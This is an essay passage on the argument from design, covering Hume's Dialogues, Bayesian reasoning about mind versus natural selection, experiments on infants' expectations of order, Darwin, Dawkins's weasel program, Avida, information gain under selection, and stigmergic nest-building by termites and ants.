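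Philo's most important reply is that a tree gives order to the tree that springs from it without knowing that order, as an animal does to its offspring and a bird to its nest. He says such cases are more common than cases in which order comes from reason. If experience is our guide, it shows several sources of order, of which he names four: reason, instinct, generation (animal reproduction) and vegetation (the growth of plants). Cleanthes has chosen reason without saying why.

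Philo says the obvious answer, that a designer gave trees the ability to reproduce, begs the question, because whether the order in plants and animals ultimately comes from design is what is in dispute. He also points out that we see reason arise from generation every day, since every builder was born, but never the reverse.

The tree passes on an order that it received, so it does not explain how there came to be trees. Someone can accept everything Philo says about it and still ask where the first one came from. But the example does refute the claim that, in our experience, order always comes directly from a mind, since al-Ash'ari could reasonably have planted an acorn and expected an oak.

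Even when a work has a maker, its quality can mislead us about how much the maker knows. Philo imagines someone admiring a fine ship and the genius of its carpenter, then finding that the carpenter is a stupid man who copied others. The art had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes and corrections. The carpenter doesn't know why the hull has the shape it has, and perhaps no one ever did. Philo suggests that a maker might likewise have botched many worlds before producing this one.

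In the last part of the book, Philo stops short of atheism and allows that the cause or causes of order in the universe probably bear some remote analogy to human intelligence. Scholars disagree about how sincere he is. The concession commits him to very little, since he has just said that a rotting turnip also bears some remote analogy to thought.

### The order in the maker's mind

A plan for a house is itself orderly, since the stairs have to reach the upper floor and the chimney has to stand above the hearth. In Part IV of the *Dialogues*, Philo argues that if order in matter needs a cause, then so does order in a mind. Cleanthes would have to trace the ideas in the divine mind to some earlier plan, and that plan to another, without end. If Cleanthes may stop at a mind whose ideas fall into order by their own nature, Philo sees no reason not to stop one step sooner, at a material world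 whose parts do the same.

Cleanthes answers that we accept causes all the time without knowing what caused them. He doesn't know what caused the deity and doesn't care: "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my inquiry." His general rule about explanation is correct. A walker who finds a hut on an empty moor may conclude that somebody built it without knowing who the builder's parents were or how human beings came to exist.

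But the hut differs from the world because the walker already knows that people exist and build huts, so she hasn't invented the builder to explain the hut. Philo says that scientists may explain particular effects by general causes that they cannot explain. Gravity, for example, accounts for tides, orbits and falling apples. Explaining one particular thing by another that is equally puzzling is different. A divine plan that contained every detail of the world would have as much order as the world, and we would know about it only by inferring it from the world.

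Many theologians would deny that God's mind contains an arrangement. Aquinas held that God has no parts, so there is nothing in God that needs arranging. That would stop the regress, but it makes God much less like a builder, whose skill lies in having many ideas and fitting them together. Cleanthes himself says, just before Philo raises the regress, that a wholly simple and unchanging mind would have no thought, reason or will, and so would not be a mind.

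The demand for an explanation applies to mindless processes too. Someone who says that teeth came from earlier teeth, or from some process that improved them, has to say where the earlier teeth or the process came from. The regress therefore favours whichever explanation starts with less order than it explains, whether or not it involves a mind. An explanation that starts with a mind holding a detailed plan does badly by that test, and so does one that starts with a tree already as complex as an oak.

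### Mind against chance, and mind against selection

Aquinas thought chance was the only alternative to direction. Later design arguments, such as William Paley's 1802 comparison of living things with a watch, get much of their appeal from how hopeless chance looks as an explanation of an eye. Probability theory helps clarify what ruling out chance establishes.

Let "mind" be the hypothesis that a mind arranged the parts directly, and "selection" the hypothesis that the arrangement came from a process that keeps what works without foreseeing it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

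P(mind | order) / P(selection | order) = [P(order | mind) / P(order | selection)] × [P(mind) / P(selection)]

The equation compares mind with selection and does not include chance. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is how much more probable mind is than selection once we have seen the order. The first ratio on the right compares how strongly each hypothesis would lead us to expect that order, and the second is how much more probable mind was than selection before we saw it.

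Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Probability before seeing the order | Probability of such order if the hypothesis is true | Probability after seeing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 10% | 60% | about 67% |
| Selection | 10% | 30% | about 33% |
| Chance | 80% | one in a billion | about one in a hundred million |

The order practically rules out chance, which was the most probable explanation beforehand. Yet mind is only twice as probable as selection, because the two were equally probable beforehand and the order was twice as likely given mind as given selection. If the order had been a thousand times less likely by chance, chance would now be even less probable, but mind would still be only twice as probable as selection.

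Suppose someone else accepts the same figures for how well each hypothesis predicts the order but starts with selection at 40 per cent, mind at 10 and chance at 50. For this person, the two ratios are 2 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/2, so selection ends up twice as probable as mind. Both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they reach different answers because they started with different probabilities.

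They would soon agree about a house. Bricks do not reproduce, and nobody knows of a mindless process that keeps good arrangements of bricks and discards bad ones. P(order | selection) is therefore tiny, and the first ratio is so large that almost any starting point leads to the conclusion that the house had a builder. For teeth, the conclusion depends on how likely a mindless process is to produce them. *The Design Argument, Part I* (2008), a set of teaching notes, uses the name "design mimickers" for the objection that causes without intelligence may produce the same effects as designers. In Hume's time, nobody had worked out such a cause in detail, so Philo could say that one might exist, but not how likely it was to produce an eye.

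P(order | mind) is hard to estimate as well. We can estimate it for a house because we know that people want shelter and can lay bricks. An unknown mind might not want eyes to exist, or might be unable to make them. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that we need independent evidence about a designer's aims and abilities to say how probable any particular arrangement would be. Assuming that the designer wanted exactly the eyes we find would make the probability high, but anyone can add such an assumption to a hypothesis after looking at the evidence, and the more specific the assumption is, the less probable it was to begin with.

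The formula also presents mind and selection as competing explanations, but they need not be. A mind could have set up selection and left it to run. Someone who believes this can agree with biologists about how eyes arose, but would need evidence for a mind from something other than eyes, such as the conditions that made selection possible.

### What infants expect of people and balls

People start making something like this inference very early in life, whether or not it is sound. In 2010 the psychologists George Newman, Frank Keil, Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn published three experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether young children and infants expect only agents to create order.

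Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children* describes the first experiment, in which the children were no older than six. The researchers told them about a playroom that changed while its owner was away, either because his sister came in or because wind blew through an open window. The children accepted that the sister could have left the room tidier or messier, but thought the wind could only have made a mess. They had great difficulty explaining why and mostly described the arrangements again.

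This fits an earlier, larger study. Friedman (2001), in *The Development of an Intuitive Understanding of Entropy*, asked 306 children aged 3 to 11 whether wind, or throwing objects into the air, could create order or disorder. Even four-year-olds saw that such events can make a mess much more easily than they can clear one up. Older children were more consistent and could use the principle in their explanations.

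Infants cannot answer questions, so Newman and colleagues measured how long they looked, assuming that babies look longer at what surprises them. Infants of 7 and 12 months watched an animated ball roll towards some blocks behind a screen. The screen then dropped to show that the blocks had gone from disordered to ordered or the reverse. For some infants, the ball had eyes and seemed to move by itself, while for others it was plain and just rolled across.

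The 12-month-olds who saw the plain ball looked longer when it seemed to have put the blocks in order. Those who saw the ball with eyes looked about equally long at the ordered and disordered results. The seven-month-olds showed no systematic difference, according to a parent's blog post, *Making messes brings babies closer to people* (2014). In another experiment, a human hand or a mechanical claw replaced the ball, and infants again seemed to expect the claw to make disorder rather than order.

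A later study by the psychologist Lili Ma tested the reverse inference, from a pattern to its cause. As Bruce Bower reported in *Science News*, babies watched nine red and yellow balls roll one at a time into a transparent tube, without seeing what had released them. The colours came either in a regular pattern, such as three yellow, three red and three yellow, or in random order. The researchers then removed a barrier to reveal either a hand or a claw. After regular patterns, babies looked much longer at the claw, as if they had expected a person.

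These results don't show that the babies were thinking about minds. A ball with eyes is not a person, and the babies may have been responding to faces, hands and self-propelled movement without supposing that anything had planned the result. It is also unclear whether the expectation is inborn. *Babies, balls and creationists* (2010), a blog post on the study, takes the infants' age as a sign that it is innate and not cultural. But a one-year-old has watched people put away toys and fold laundry for months. Seven-month-olds showed no effect, which fits the idea that infants learn the link, although a late-maturing instinct would produce the same result.

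Even if the expectation were inborn, that would not make it true of everything. An expectation formed among people, toys and laundry could be very reliable there and still be no evidence of how teeth began. Newman and colleagues suggest that people may carry the link between agents and order over to patterns that unintentional processes have produced. But an expectation isn't childish or false just because babies share it, since they also expect solid objects not to pass through one another. Newman told Yale Scientific that the research neither supports nor disproves intelligent design.

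Keil and Newman (2015), in *Order, Order Everywhere, and Only an Agent to Think*, suggest that infants may infer agents from order more accurately than older children and adults do. That is plausible if infants make the inference only about things like blocks, while adults apply it to galaxies. It may also be hard to argue people out of this inference. Recker, in *How to Confuse Organisms with Mousetraps*, distinguishes between refuting a design argument rationally and making it psychologically unconvincing, and thinks that philosophers have often done the first without the second.

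Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested whether adults simply associate order with agents or reason about what could have caused it. They showed 60 people a staircase whose steps played notes, like a xylophone. A curtain then covered the staircase and a tune played. Participants rated whether a billiard ball had rolled down the steps or a cartoon character called Fred had been on them, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

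On one staircase, the notes ran in order from high to low, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. People who heard that scale tended to attribute it to the ball, with an average rating of −0.72. On another staircase, the notes were jumbled, so a ball could not have played the scale, and people tended to attribute the same tune to Fred, at +1.07. People attributed a jumbled tune on the orderly staircase to Fred most firmly of all, at +1.2. The tune had no order, but a ball could not have produced it.

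So these people inferred an agent when the mindless alternative could not explain what they had heard, not simply because the sounds were ordered. Someone following the odds formula would reason the same way. The experiment made that easy, because the researchers had told them that there were only two possible causes and had shown them how the staircase worked. A person looking at an eye hasn't been told the possible causes and may never have seen a mindless process make anything like it. Schachner and Kim suggest that people see agents behind the order in nature partly because they don't fully understand natural selection.

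## How natural selection builds without foresight

Charles Darwin also used a house to explain natural selection. In the second volume of *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868), he imagined an architect who puts up a fine building without cut stone. The architect chooses stones from the fragments at the foot of a cliff, using wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. The stones stand for variations, the small inherited differences between members of a species. The choosing stands for selection, and the building for an organism whose parts fit together.

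Darwin was answering critics who said that selection explains nothing unless we know what caused each variation. Suppose someone who had never seen a house learned why wedge-shaped fragments of stone went into the arches and flat ones onto the roof. He would be unreasonable to complain that he had learned nothing because nobody could say how each fragment got its shape.

The fragments' shapes have causes, such as the type of rock, the slope of the cliff and the storm that brought the pieces down. But Darwin says "there is no relation between these laws and the purpose" that a fragment serves in the building. Similarly, when biologists call variations random, they mean roughly that a variation has causes but its usefulness is not one of them.

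The comparison has an obvious flaw because it includes an architect, who can picture an arch before it exists and set aside a good wedge for later. If natural selection needed someone with that foresight, Aquinas would have been right that the order in teeth requires a mind.

Darwin says that the man who first kept a pigeon with a slightly enlarged gullet never dreamed that he was starting the pouter, a breed that inflates its throat. He preferred one bird to another and had no plan for the breed. Yet Darwin thought that such choices had changed some domestic animals so much that a naturalist who found them in the wild would put them in separate genera. The breeders used their minds to choose birds, but they didn't foresee the final result. Natural selection works without even a preference for certain birds. A hawk hunting only for food catches the slowest pigeons, which makes the next generation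 a little faster.

### Gray's guided variations

The American botanist Asa Gray, a Christian and a friend of Darwin's, defended natural selection in the United States but did not want to leave the variations to accident. He suggested that something had led variation along beneficial lines, as a farmer leads a stream along irrigation channels. In the house analogy, somebody shaped the stones before they fell. Selection would still take place, but whoever shaped the stones would deserve much of the credit for the building.

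Gray had a point, since selection can only keep variations that occur. Similarly, no one could build an arch from a cliff's fallen stones if they were all round pebbles.

Darwin asked in reply whether the Creator had made the rock break as it did so that the builder could have his house. He argued that it is no easier to believe that God made pigeons' tails vary so that fanciers could breed fantails, or made dogs vary so that people could breed a savage one to pin down bulls for sport. If nobody guided the variations in dogs, he saw no reason to think anybody guided those in wild animals, because both sets of variations are of the same kind and follow the same laws. He added that guidance would make much of nature superfluous, including the many harmful variations and the surplus of young that leads to a struggle for existence.

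This is a good argument against a guide who supplies mainly useful variations, but it is weaker against one who supplies every kind and lets selection sort them. Darwin did not claim to have settled the theological question. He wrote that an omniscient Creator would foresee everything, and he found that difficulty as insoluble as that of free will and predestination.

In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück did an experiment that bears on Gray's idea. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, each from a few cells, and then exposed them all to a virus that kills most such bacteria. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to become resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, many had few or no survivors, and an occasional one had a great many. This indicates that resistance arose by mutation at various times before the virus arrived, when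 it was not yet useful. The cultures with the most survivors were those in which a mutant appeared early and had time to leave many descendants.

Later work showed that some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others and that stress can raise the overall mutation rate, so not all variations are equally likely. But with a few disputed exceptions, an organism's need for a particular mutation does not make that mutation more likely. Someone can still believe that God caused particular mutations in a way that no statistics would reveal, but then the pattern of variation is no evidence for that belief.

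### What takes the place of foresight

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual has. When all three conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, and nothing has to be aware of this for it to happen.

In the simplest case, an asexual population with two variants, the arithmetic is:

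p′ / (1 − p′) = w × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the variant's share of the population now, p′ is its share in the next generation, and w is how many offspring its bearers leave for each one that the others leave. If w is 1.01, an advantage of 1 per cent, the variant goes from one individual in a thousand to 999 in a thousand in about 1,400 generations. A naturalist watching for a few years would probably see no difference.

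The formula leaves out luck, which matters a lot while a variant is rare. A new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise, its few bearers get eaten or fail to breed, and it disappears. Most beneficial mutations are lost this way, but selection still works because so many arise.

Natural selection retains the results of past trials but makes no predictions, unlike an architect, who predicts that an arch will stand. Every living animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that all reproduced, so its body is a partial record of what worked for them. In *An Alien God*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that we reflect which organisms survived, and these may not be the ones it would have been wise to keep.

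This record can substitute for much of foresight as long as the future resembles the past. A snowshoe hare begins to turn white in autumn, before the snow comes. It does this without forecasting the weather, because shortening days trigger the change, and hares that responded this way were harder to see in past winters. When the snow comes late, the hare turns white anyway and stands out against brown ground. Yudkowsky gives the example of the human taste for rich food, which served our ancestors well because calories were reliably scarce. An engineer who thought ahead would have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone gaining too much weight.

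Aristotle argued that teeth are too regularly useful to be a coincidence, but he lacked the alternative explanation of selection with inheritance. Parents pass on their way of growing teeth, much as the potter's dented mould passes on its dent. Teeth varied slightly, and animals whose teeth chewed better left more descendants. Inheritance also lets improvements build up, since the next useful dent goes into a mould that already has the first.

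This supports Aristotle in one respect, because what front teeth do helps to explain why they are there. They are sharp today partly because sharp teeth tore food well in the past. Gray praised Darwin in 1874 for bringing teleology back into natural science, and Darwin replied that the remark pleased him. But the philosopher John Wilkins writes in a blog post, *God and evolution 3* (2013), that under natural selection purpose comes only after the adapted part has evolved. The first slightly sharper tooth appeared by accident, and its copies are there many generations later because they help to tear food.

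Le Clerc had asked where unconscious builders could have got their skill, if not from a mind. Natural selection is an answer for teeth and roots, since it can give direction to things whose ancestors had none.

### A phrase from random letters

People who doubt this often think of selection as a series of lucky throws. The biologist Richard Dawkins tried to correct that impression in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Counting spaces, the line has 28 characters, and each can be one of 26 letters or a space. The number of possible strings is

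27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

A computer typing a billion random strings a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to type that many, more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

Dawkins's program started with a random string and copied it many times, with occasional random errors. It picked the copy most like the target phrase, however slight the resemblance, and bred the next generation from that one. The program reached the phrase in 43 generations on its first run, and in 64 and 41 on two more runs.

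A simpler procedure shows why keeping partial successes makes such a difference. Take one random string, keep every letter that is already right, and redraw all the others at random. Each wrong letter has a 26/27 chance of still being wrong after a round, so after t rounds the expected number of wrong letters is

28 × (26/27)ᵗ

On average, about four letters are still wrong after 50 rounds and less than one after 100. The last letter becomes correct after about 105 rounds on average. A phrase twice as long would need only about 18 more, although doubling the length squares the number of possible strings. Dawkins's program did not lock correct letters, so copying could change them again. It needed fewer generations because it tried many copies in each.

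Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens applied the same reasoning to genes in 2010. If each gene can improve independently, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of genes. With 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of improving per round, about 390 rounds are enough.

The standard objection to Dawkins's program is that he supplied the target, since the computer compared every string with the finished line. Dawkins himself said the model was misleading in this way, because evolution has no distant goal. The program also selects a string with twelve correct letters over one with eleven even if both are gibberish, whereas a half-formed organ has to be of some use to the animal that has it. The example shows that selection is better than random typing, but not that it can produce something complicated that nobody specified.

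### Programs that nobody wrote

Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami tested that in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2003. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processing time. The first program in each population could copy itself but do nothing else of interest.

The researchers gave extra processing time to any program that performed one of nine logical operations on numbers from its environment. The hardest, called EQU, compares two binary numbers and puts a 1 wherever their digits agree. The only logical instruction available to the programs was NAND, which puts a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. To perform EQU, a program has to combine at least five NANDs in the right way and move numbers around correctly between them. The researchers rewarded programs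 for the operations they performed and did not compare them with any finished program.

When all nine operations earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of another 50 populations evolved it when only EQU earned a reward, although they produced more different programs on average. In the successful populations, EQU evolved from parts that already earned rewards. No particular simpler operation was essential, since EQU could still evolve when some of them earned no reward.

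The first program to perform EQU typically differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it also depended on many earlier ones. Some of those earlier mutations were harmful when they appeared. The programs carrying them survived for a while anyway, and a later mutation happened to make those mutations useful.

The experimenters still decided what to reward, and the simpler operations they rewarded are natural components of EQU. So the result shows that selection can assemble a complicated mechanism without a plan if useful intermediate steps exist. Biologists have to work out case by case whether such steps existed for a given organ. For eyes, they seem to have existed. Among living molluscs, some limpets have simple light-sensitive cups, the nautilus has a pinhole eye without a lens, and the octopus has an eye with a lens. All of these eyes are useful to the animals that have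 them.

Hume's Philo could only suggest that such order might have a mindless source. Avida is a working example of one, and we can learn something about when selection fails from the 50 populations that never evolved EQU.

### How much information selection can gather

According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a process that obtains information about the environment. In 1961 he estimated how fast it does this, measuring the information in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

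Suppose a variant starts in a share p of the population and selection carries it to everyone. Kimura counted this as log₂(1/p) bits. A variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 therefore contributes 10 bits. The process has a price, because the individuals without the variant have to die early or leave fewer offspring. J. B. S. Haldane had calculated that, in the simplest case, the total of these selective deaths is about ln(1/p) times the size of the population, or about 6.9 populations' worth in this example, however quickly or slowly the change happens. Dividing one quantity by the other gives

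information gained per generation = L / ln 2

where L is the price paid in each generation. Kimura took L to be 0.199, which means roughly that selection removes a fifth of the population every generation, and got 0.29 bits. At about one generation a year, that adds up to something like 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the major groups of animals appeared.

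By the same measure, Dawkins's phrase contains about 133 bits (log₂ of 1.2 × 10⁴⁰). At Kimura's rate, natural selection would take about 460 generations to accumulate that much information. Dawkins's program was faster because it selected more severely, keeping only one copy in each generation.

Kimura ignored chance by treating the population as if it were infinitely large. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that allows for chance. They imagine the same population evolving many times over, with selection and without it, and measure how far apart the two sets of outcomes are:

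D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes u, where ψ(u) is the probability of u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without selection. If selection always puts the same letters at n sites in the DNA and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits, because choosing one of DNA's four letters takes two bits.

The limit on how much D can grow in one generation is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩, where C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

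N is the number of individuals in the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. In the formula for C, x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's number of offspring relative to the average. The angle brackets mean an average over the states the population might be in. The proof covers the standard models of constant-size populations, with or without the mixing of genes through sex.

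Suppose half of an asexual population of 1,000 leaves 10 per cent more offspring than average and the other half 10 per cent fewer. C is then about 0.0072, and selection can add at most about seven bits of information in that generation. If everyone leaves the same number of offspring, C is zero and selection adds no information.

The factor N makes this limit far looser than Kimura's. Selection can influence the outcome each time an individual becomes a parent, which happens at least N times per generation. But it comes near the limit only when it is weak. At the other extreme, if only the bearer of one new variant breeds, the variant takes over in a single generation. This yields only one bit per unit, because most of the selection goes into forcing the population along a very unlikely path. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit because it only biases changes that happen mostly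 by chance.

Selection can build up a lot of information across a genome while barely affecting any single site. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites in their DNA that each affected a trait slightly. Selection biased each site by less than a tenth of a bit, but together the sites held 88 bits about the trait. For humans, they calculate that selection could in theory fill a tenth of the genome with information, about 6 × 10⁸ bits, in a million generations, assuming an effective population of 10,000 and a value of 0.03 for C. They don't think this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore less efficient, and changing conditions would have erased some of the information.

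Mutation also keeps destroying the information that selection has accumulated, so part of the cost of selection goes into maintaining that information. Hledík and colleagues have no general limit on how much information a given cost can maintain. For a single site with mutation rate μ in a population of size N, they find that strong selection maintains about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, and weak selection up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)], which is usually far more.

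These figures measure how much selection changed the odds, not ingenuity. A bit that goes into a peacock's tail feather, useless except for attracting peahens, counts as much as a bit that goes into an eye.

### Where the lack of foresight shows

If selection only keeps what has already worked, its products should have certain faults, and they do.

Natural selection cannot favor a change that is harmful now for the sake of a later benefit. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina. Their nerves come out at the front and pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. The octopus retina is the other way round and has no blind spot. As Yudkowsky explains in *An Alien God*, an engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in the same redesign. A mutation that turned the cells without rerouting the nerves would leave the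 animal blind, so selection would act against it even if the finished eye would have been better. Some biologists have found advantages in our arrangement, such as a better supply of nutrients to the light-sensitive cells, but the blind spot is still a disadvantage.

Selection is also limited to modifying inherited anatomy. The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, runs down past the voice box into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe, this detour is about four metres long, while a direct route would be a small fraction of that. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short path to the gills, behind one of the arteries that supply them. As the necks of land animals lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the nerve stayed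 hooked behind the artery and grew longer. Each extra millimetre did the animal very little harm, while a direct route would have required the embryo to develop differently.

The right-hand nerve makes a similar loop under another artery. In fewer than one person in a hundred, it goes straight to the voice box, but these people also have an abnormal artery. So a direct nerve is possible, but it seems to come only with other changes. An engineer could avoid this kind of linked change, but selection usually cannot.

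Adaptations also work against each other. Foxes are adapted to catch rabbits, which are adapted to escape them. Yudkowsky remarks that he wouldn't design a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. The conflict makes sense if selection acts separately in each breeding population. It happens within species too. Forest trees grow a great deal of wood to lift their leaves above their neighbours'. They would all get about as much light if they all stayed short, but then a tree that grew a little taller than the rest would do better. Conflicts even occur inside a single animal. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA, the t haplotype, that gets into around nine-tenths of their offspring instead of half. This lets it spread even though mice that inherit two copies usually die or, if male, are sterile.

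Natural selection should not produce a feature in one species solely for the good of another. Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that a proven case would annihilate his theory. The rattlesnake's rattle warns people walking nearby, but it must have helped rattlesnakes too, perhaps by keeping large animals from stepping on them.

These faults do not strictly rule out a designer, since human designers also keep old layouts, such as medieval street plans. But the theory of selection and common descent predicts the nerve's detour around an artery that corresponds to one in fish. To explain the detour by design, we would have to assume that the designer had some reason for it, and our only evidence of that reason would be the nerve itself.

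### Do the conditions for evolution need a designer?

Someone can accept all this and still see design in the conditions that make evolution possible. The theologian Rope Kojonen argues in *The Compatibility of Evolution and Design* (2021) that these conditions are very demanding. Among all possible organisms, the workable ones have to be similar enough for small changes to lead from one to another. If nature meets these conditions, he thinks, that may point to a designer. This resembles Gray's proposal, except that the designer sets up the conditions for evolution rather than guiding individual variations.

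Experience with evolutionary algorithms, programs that solve problems by mutation and selection, gives the argument some support. These programs rarely work at the first attempt. Programmers have to choose the population size, the mutation rate and the rule for picking parents, and a bad choice can stop all progress.

Selection also needs a problem in which small changes can bring improvement. If it were used to improve a lock and its key, it would get stuck with the first crude pair that worked, because almost any change to either one would make both useless. In 2014 Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues analysed genetic sequences that bring no benefit until a large part of them is correct, and found that simple evolution could not reach them in any reasonable time. In Avida, EQU likewise failed to evolve when it was the only function rewarded.

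David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than blind search. If natural selection does better than blind search on Earth, the problems here must suit it, and one can ask why they do.

Part of the reply is that in nearly all possible problems, the quality of one solution gives no information about the quality of a similar one. In a world like that, moving a brick by a millimetre would be as likely to turn a house into rubble as to leave it standing. Selection would fail there, but so would every builder, because what anyone learned from one wall would be useless for the next. Minds therefore depend on much the same regularities as selection does. If those regularities need a mind to explain them, that mind cannot have gained its skill as every known mind has, by learning from a world that was already regular.

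Evolution also doesn't need someone to set everything by hand. The enzymes that copy and repair DNA affect the mutation rate, and they are products of selection. Selection also shaped how embryos develop, which influences what variations are likely to be harmless. Organisms with thousands of genes can also change in many more ways than a lock can, so a variant that is stuck in one respect may still improve in another. Many evolutionary algorithms handle only a few dozen variables, but in 2017 a team at Uber used a fairly simple method of mutation and selection to evolve game-playing neural networks with more than four million adjustable numbers.

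It is also hard to say how surprising the preconditions are. To call them improbable, we would need to know which other laws of nature were possible and how likely each was. We can estimate the chance of typing a line of *Hamlet* at random because we know how many keys there are, but nobody has a comparable list of possible universes.

Natural selection needs things that already copy themselves with inherited differences, so it cannot explain the first of them. It also relies on the laws of chemistry and the regularity of nature, which it does not explain. Chemists are studying how simple molecules could have begun to copy themselves, and so far they have parts of an answer. A believer in design may therefore still hold that there was a mind at the start, though the fit between teeth and food is no longer separate evidence for one.

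## Builders that follow local rules

In *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds*, Zachariah, Singh and colleagues (2020) tested mounds of *Odontotermes obesus*, a fungus-farming termite. Each mound has a dense, strong core inside a porous shell that the termites constantly remodel. The shell keeps in the moisture that the fungus needs and lets wind ventilate the mound. The mounds' safety margin against collapse is orders of magnitude higher than that of human buildings.

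Natural selection explains how termites came to build mounds, but not how a particular colony builds one from bare ground. No termite is there for the whole job. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) describes an eight-foot mound in Namibia that takes a year to build. During that time, many of the workers die, and wind and rain erode the structure.

### How the work coordinates itself

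In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that each insect responds to what others have already built. He called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for "mark" or "goad" and "work". According to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*, he wanted to explain how insects that act separately can build as if something organised them centrally.

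*The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* gives the general form of a stigmergic rule: when the structure is in state X, perform action Y. An insect that follows such rules can leave or join the work at any point, because the structure's current state determines the insect's next action.

Following such rules can also cause a builder to make serious mistakes. The mud wasp *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over the entrance to its nest tunnel. In the 1970s, the biologist Andrew Smith made a hole in a wasp's funnel, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. A round hole in mud normally prompts the wasp to start a funnel. A builder with a mental picture of the finished nest would presumably have patched the hole.

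Termites build pillars and arches in several steps. The first three below follow an account by the biologist Scott Camazine, which *Brain basis of self* quotes:

1. Termites wander over flat ground, picking up and dropping pellets of soil. By chance, some pellets land close together.
2. A small heap makes passing termites more likely to drop their pellets there, so it grows into a pillar.
3. The pillar changes how nearby termites behave, and what they build next provides new stimuli.
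4. Where two pillars stand close together, termites add pellets to the facing sides until the tops meet in an arch.

The second step is positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. This is why pillars form without any termite choosing where to put them. If the same termites started again on the same ground, they would probably build similar pillars in different places.

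### Measuring and simulating nests

Anaïs Khuong, Guy Theraulaz and colleagues studied these rules in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, in a 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They measured how the ants' structures grew in three dimensions and how individual ants picked up and dropped building material. Two kinds of interaction coordinated the work. Ants added a pheromone, a chemical signal, to the material, and this encouraged others to drop more in the same place. They also used their bodies to gauge height, and began to build sideways from a pillar once it was tall enough for an ant to fit under the roof.

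The researchers then put these behaviours into a computer simulation that included some randomness. The simulation reproduced the regular spacing of the pillars, the caps that spread from their tops and merged into a roof, and the ants' later remodelling, even though it contained no representation of a nest.

In the simulation, the shape of the nest depended heavily on how long the pheromone lasted. A simplified calculation shows why it could matter so much. If ants drop *a* pellets a minute at some spot and the scent of each lasts τ minutes on average, the spot settles at about

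active scent = a × τ

measured in fresh pellets. At two pellets a minute, a scent that lasts 30 minutes builds up to the strength of 60 fresh pellets, while one that lasts 5 minutes never gets beyond 10. If ants need a strength of 20 before they reliably add more, only the first spot becomes a pillar. *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor* reports that a model by Khuong and colleagues could reproduce the nests of three *Lasius* species by changing only how fast the pheromone evaporated. So a small inherited change in one chemical might give a species a different kind of house.

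In 2021, Alexander Heyde, L. Mahadevan and colleagues published a study in the same journal of a more elaborate structure, the nest of the African termite *Apicotermes lamani*. They scanned nests with tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, and measured the regularly spaced floors and the straight and spiral ramps that connect them. Their model used equations for how the densities of mud, termites and pheromone change over time and affect one another, rather than tracking individual termites. The equations had solutions with floors and ramps whose statistics matched those of the real nests.

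*Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour* describes an earlier simulation that followed individual termites. Lijie Guo, Theraulaz and colleagues adapted the ant model to termites that move earth from the floor of a gallery to its ceiling. By changing the model's parameters, they also obtained the spiral ramps.

These models show that local rules are enough to produce such structures, but they are weaker evidence about which rules the insects follow. Several studies have cast doubt on the idea that a pheromone in the soil guides termites. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* describes a model that produces key features of *Nasutitermes* tree nests with surface curvature as the only trigger. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* argues for evaporation and notes that researchers still disagree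 about which signals matter. Curvature and evaporation are hard to tell apart, because water evaporates fastest from tips and ridges. *Validating a termite-inspired construction coordination mechanism using an autonomous robot* (Carey, Bardunias and colleagues, 2021) examines the related idea that termites which build large savannah mounds drop soil at the edge of the humid region.

In all of these proposals, the insects build without a plan of the nest. Termites have some memory and a sense of their own posture and movement, but researchers generally consider these abilities too limited to explain the whole structure.

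### Robots that build to order

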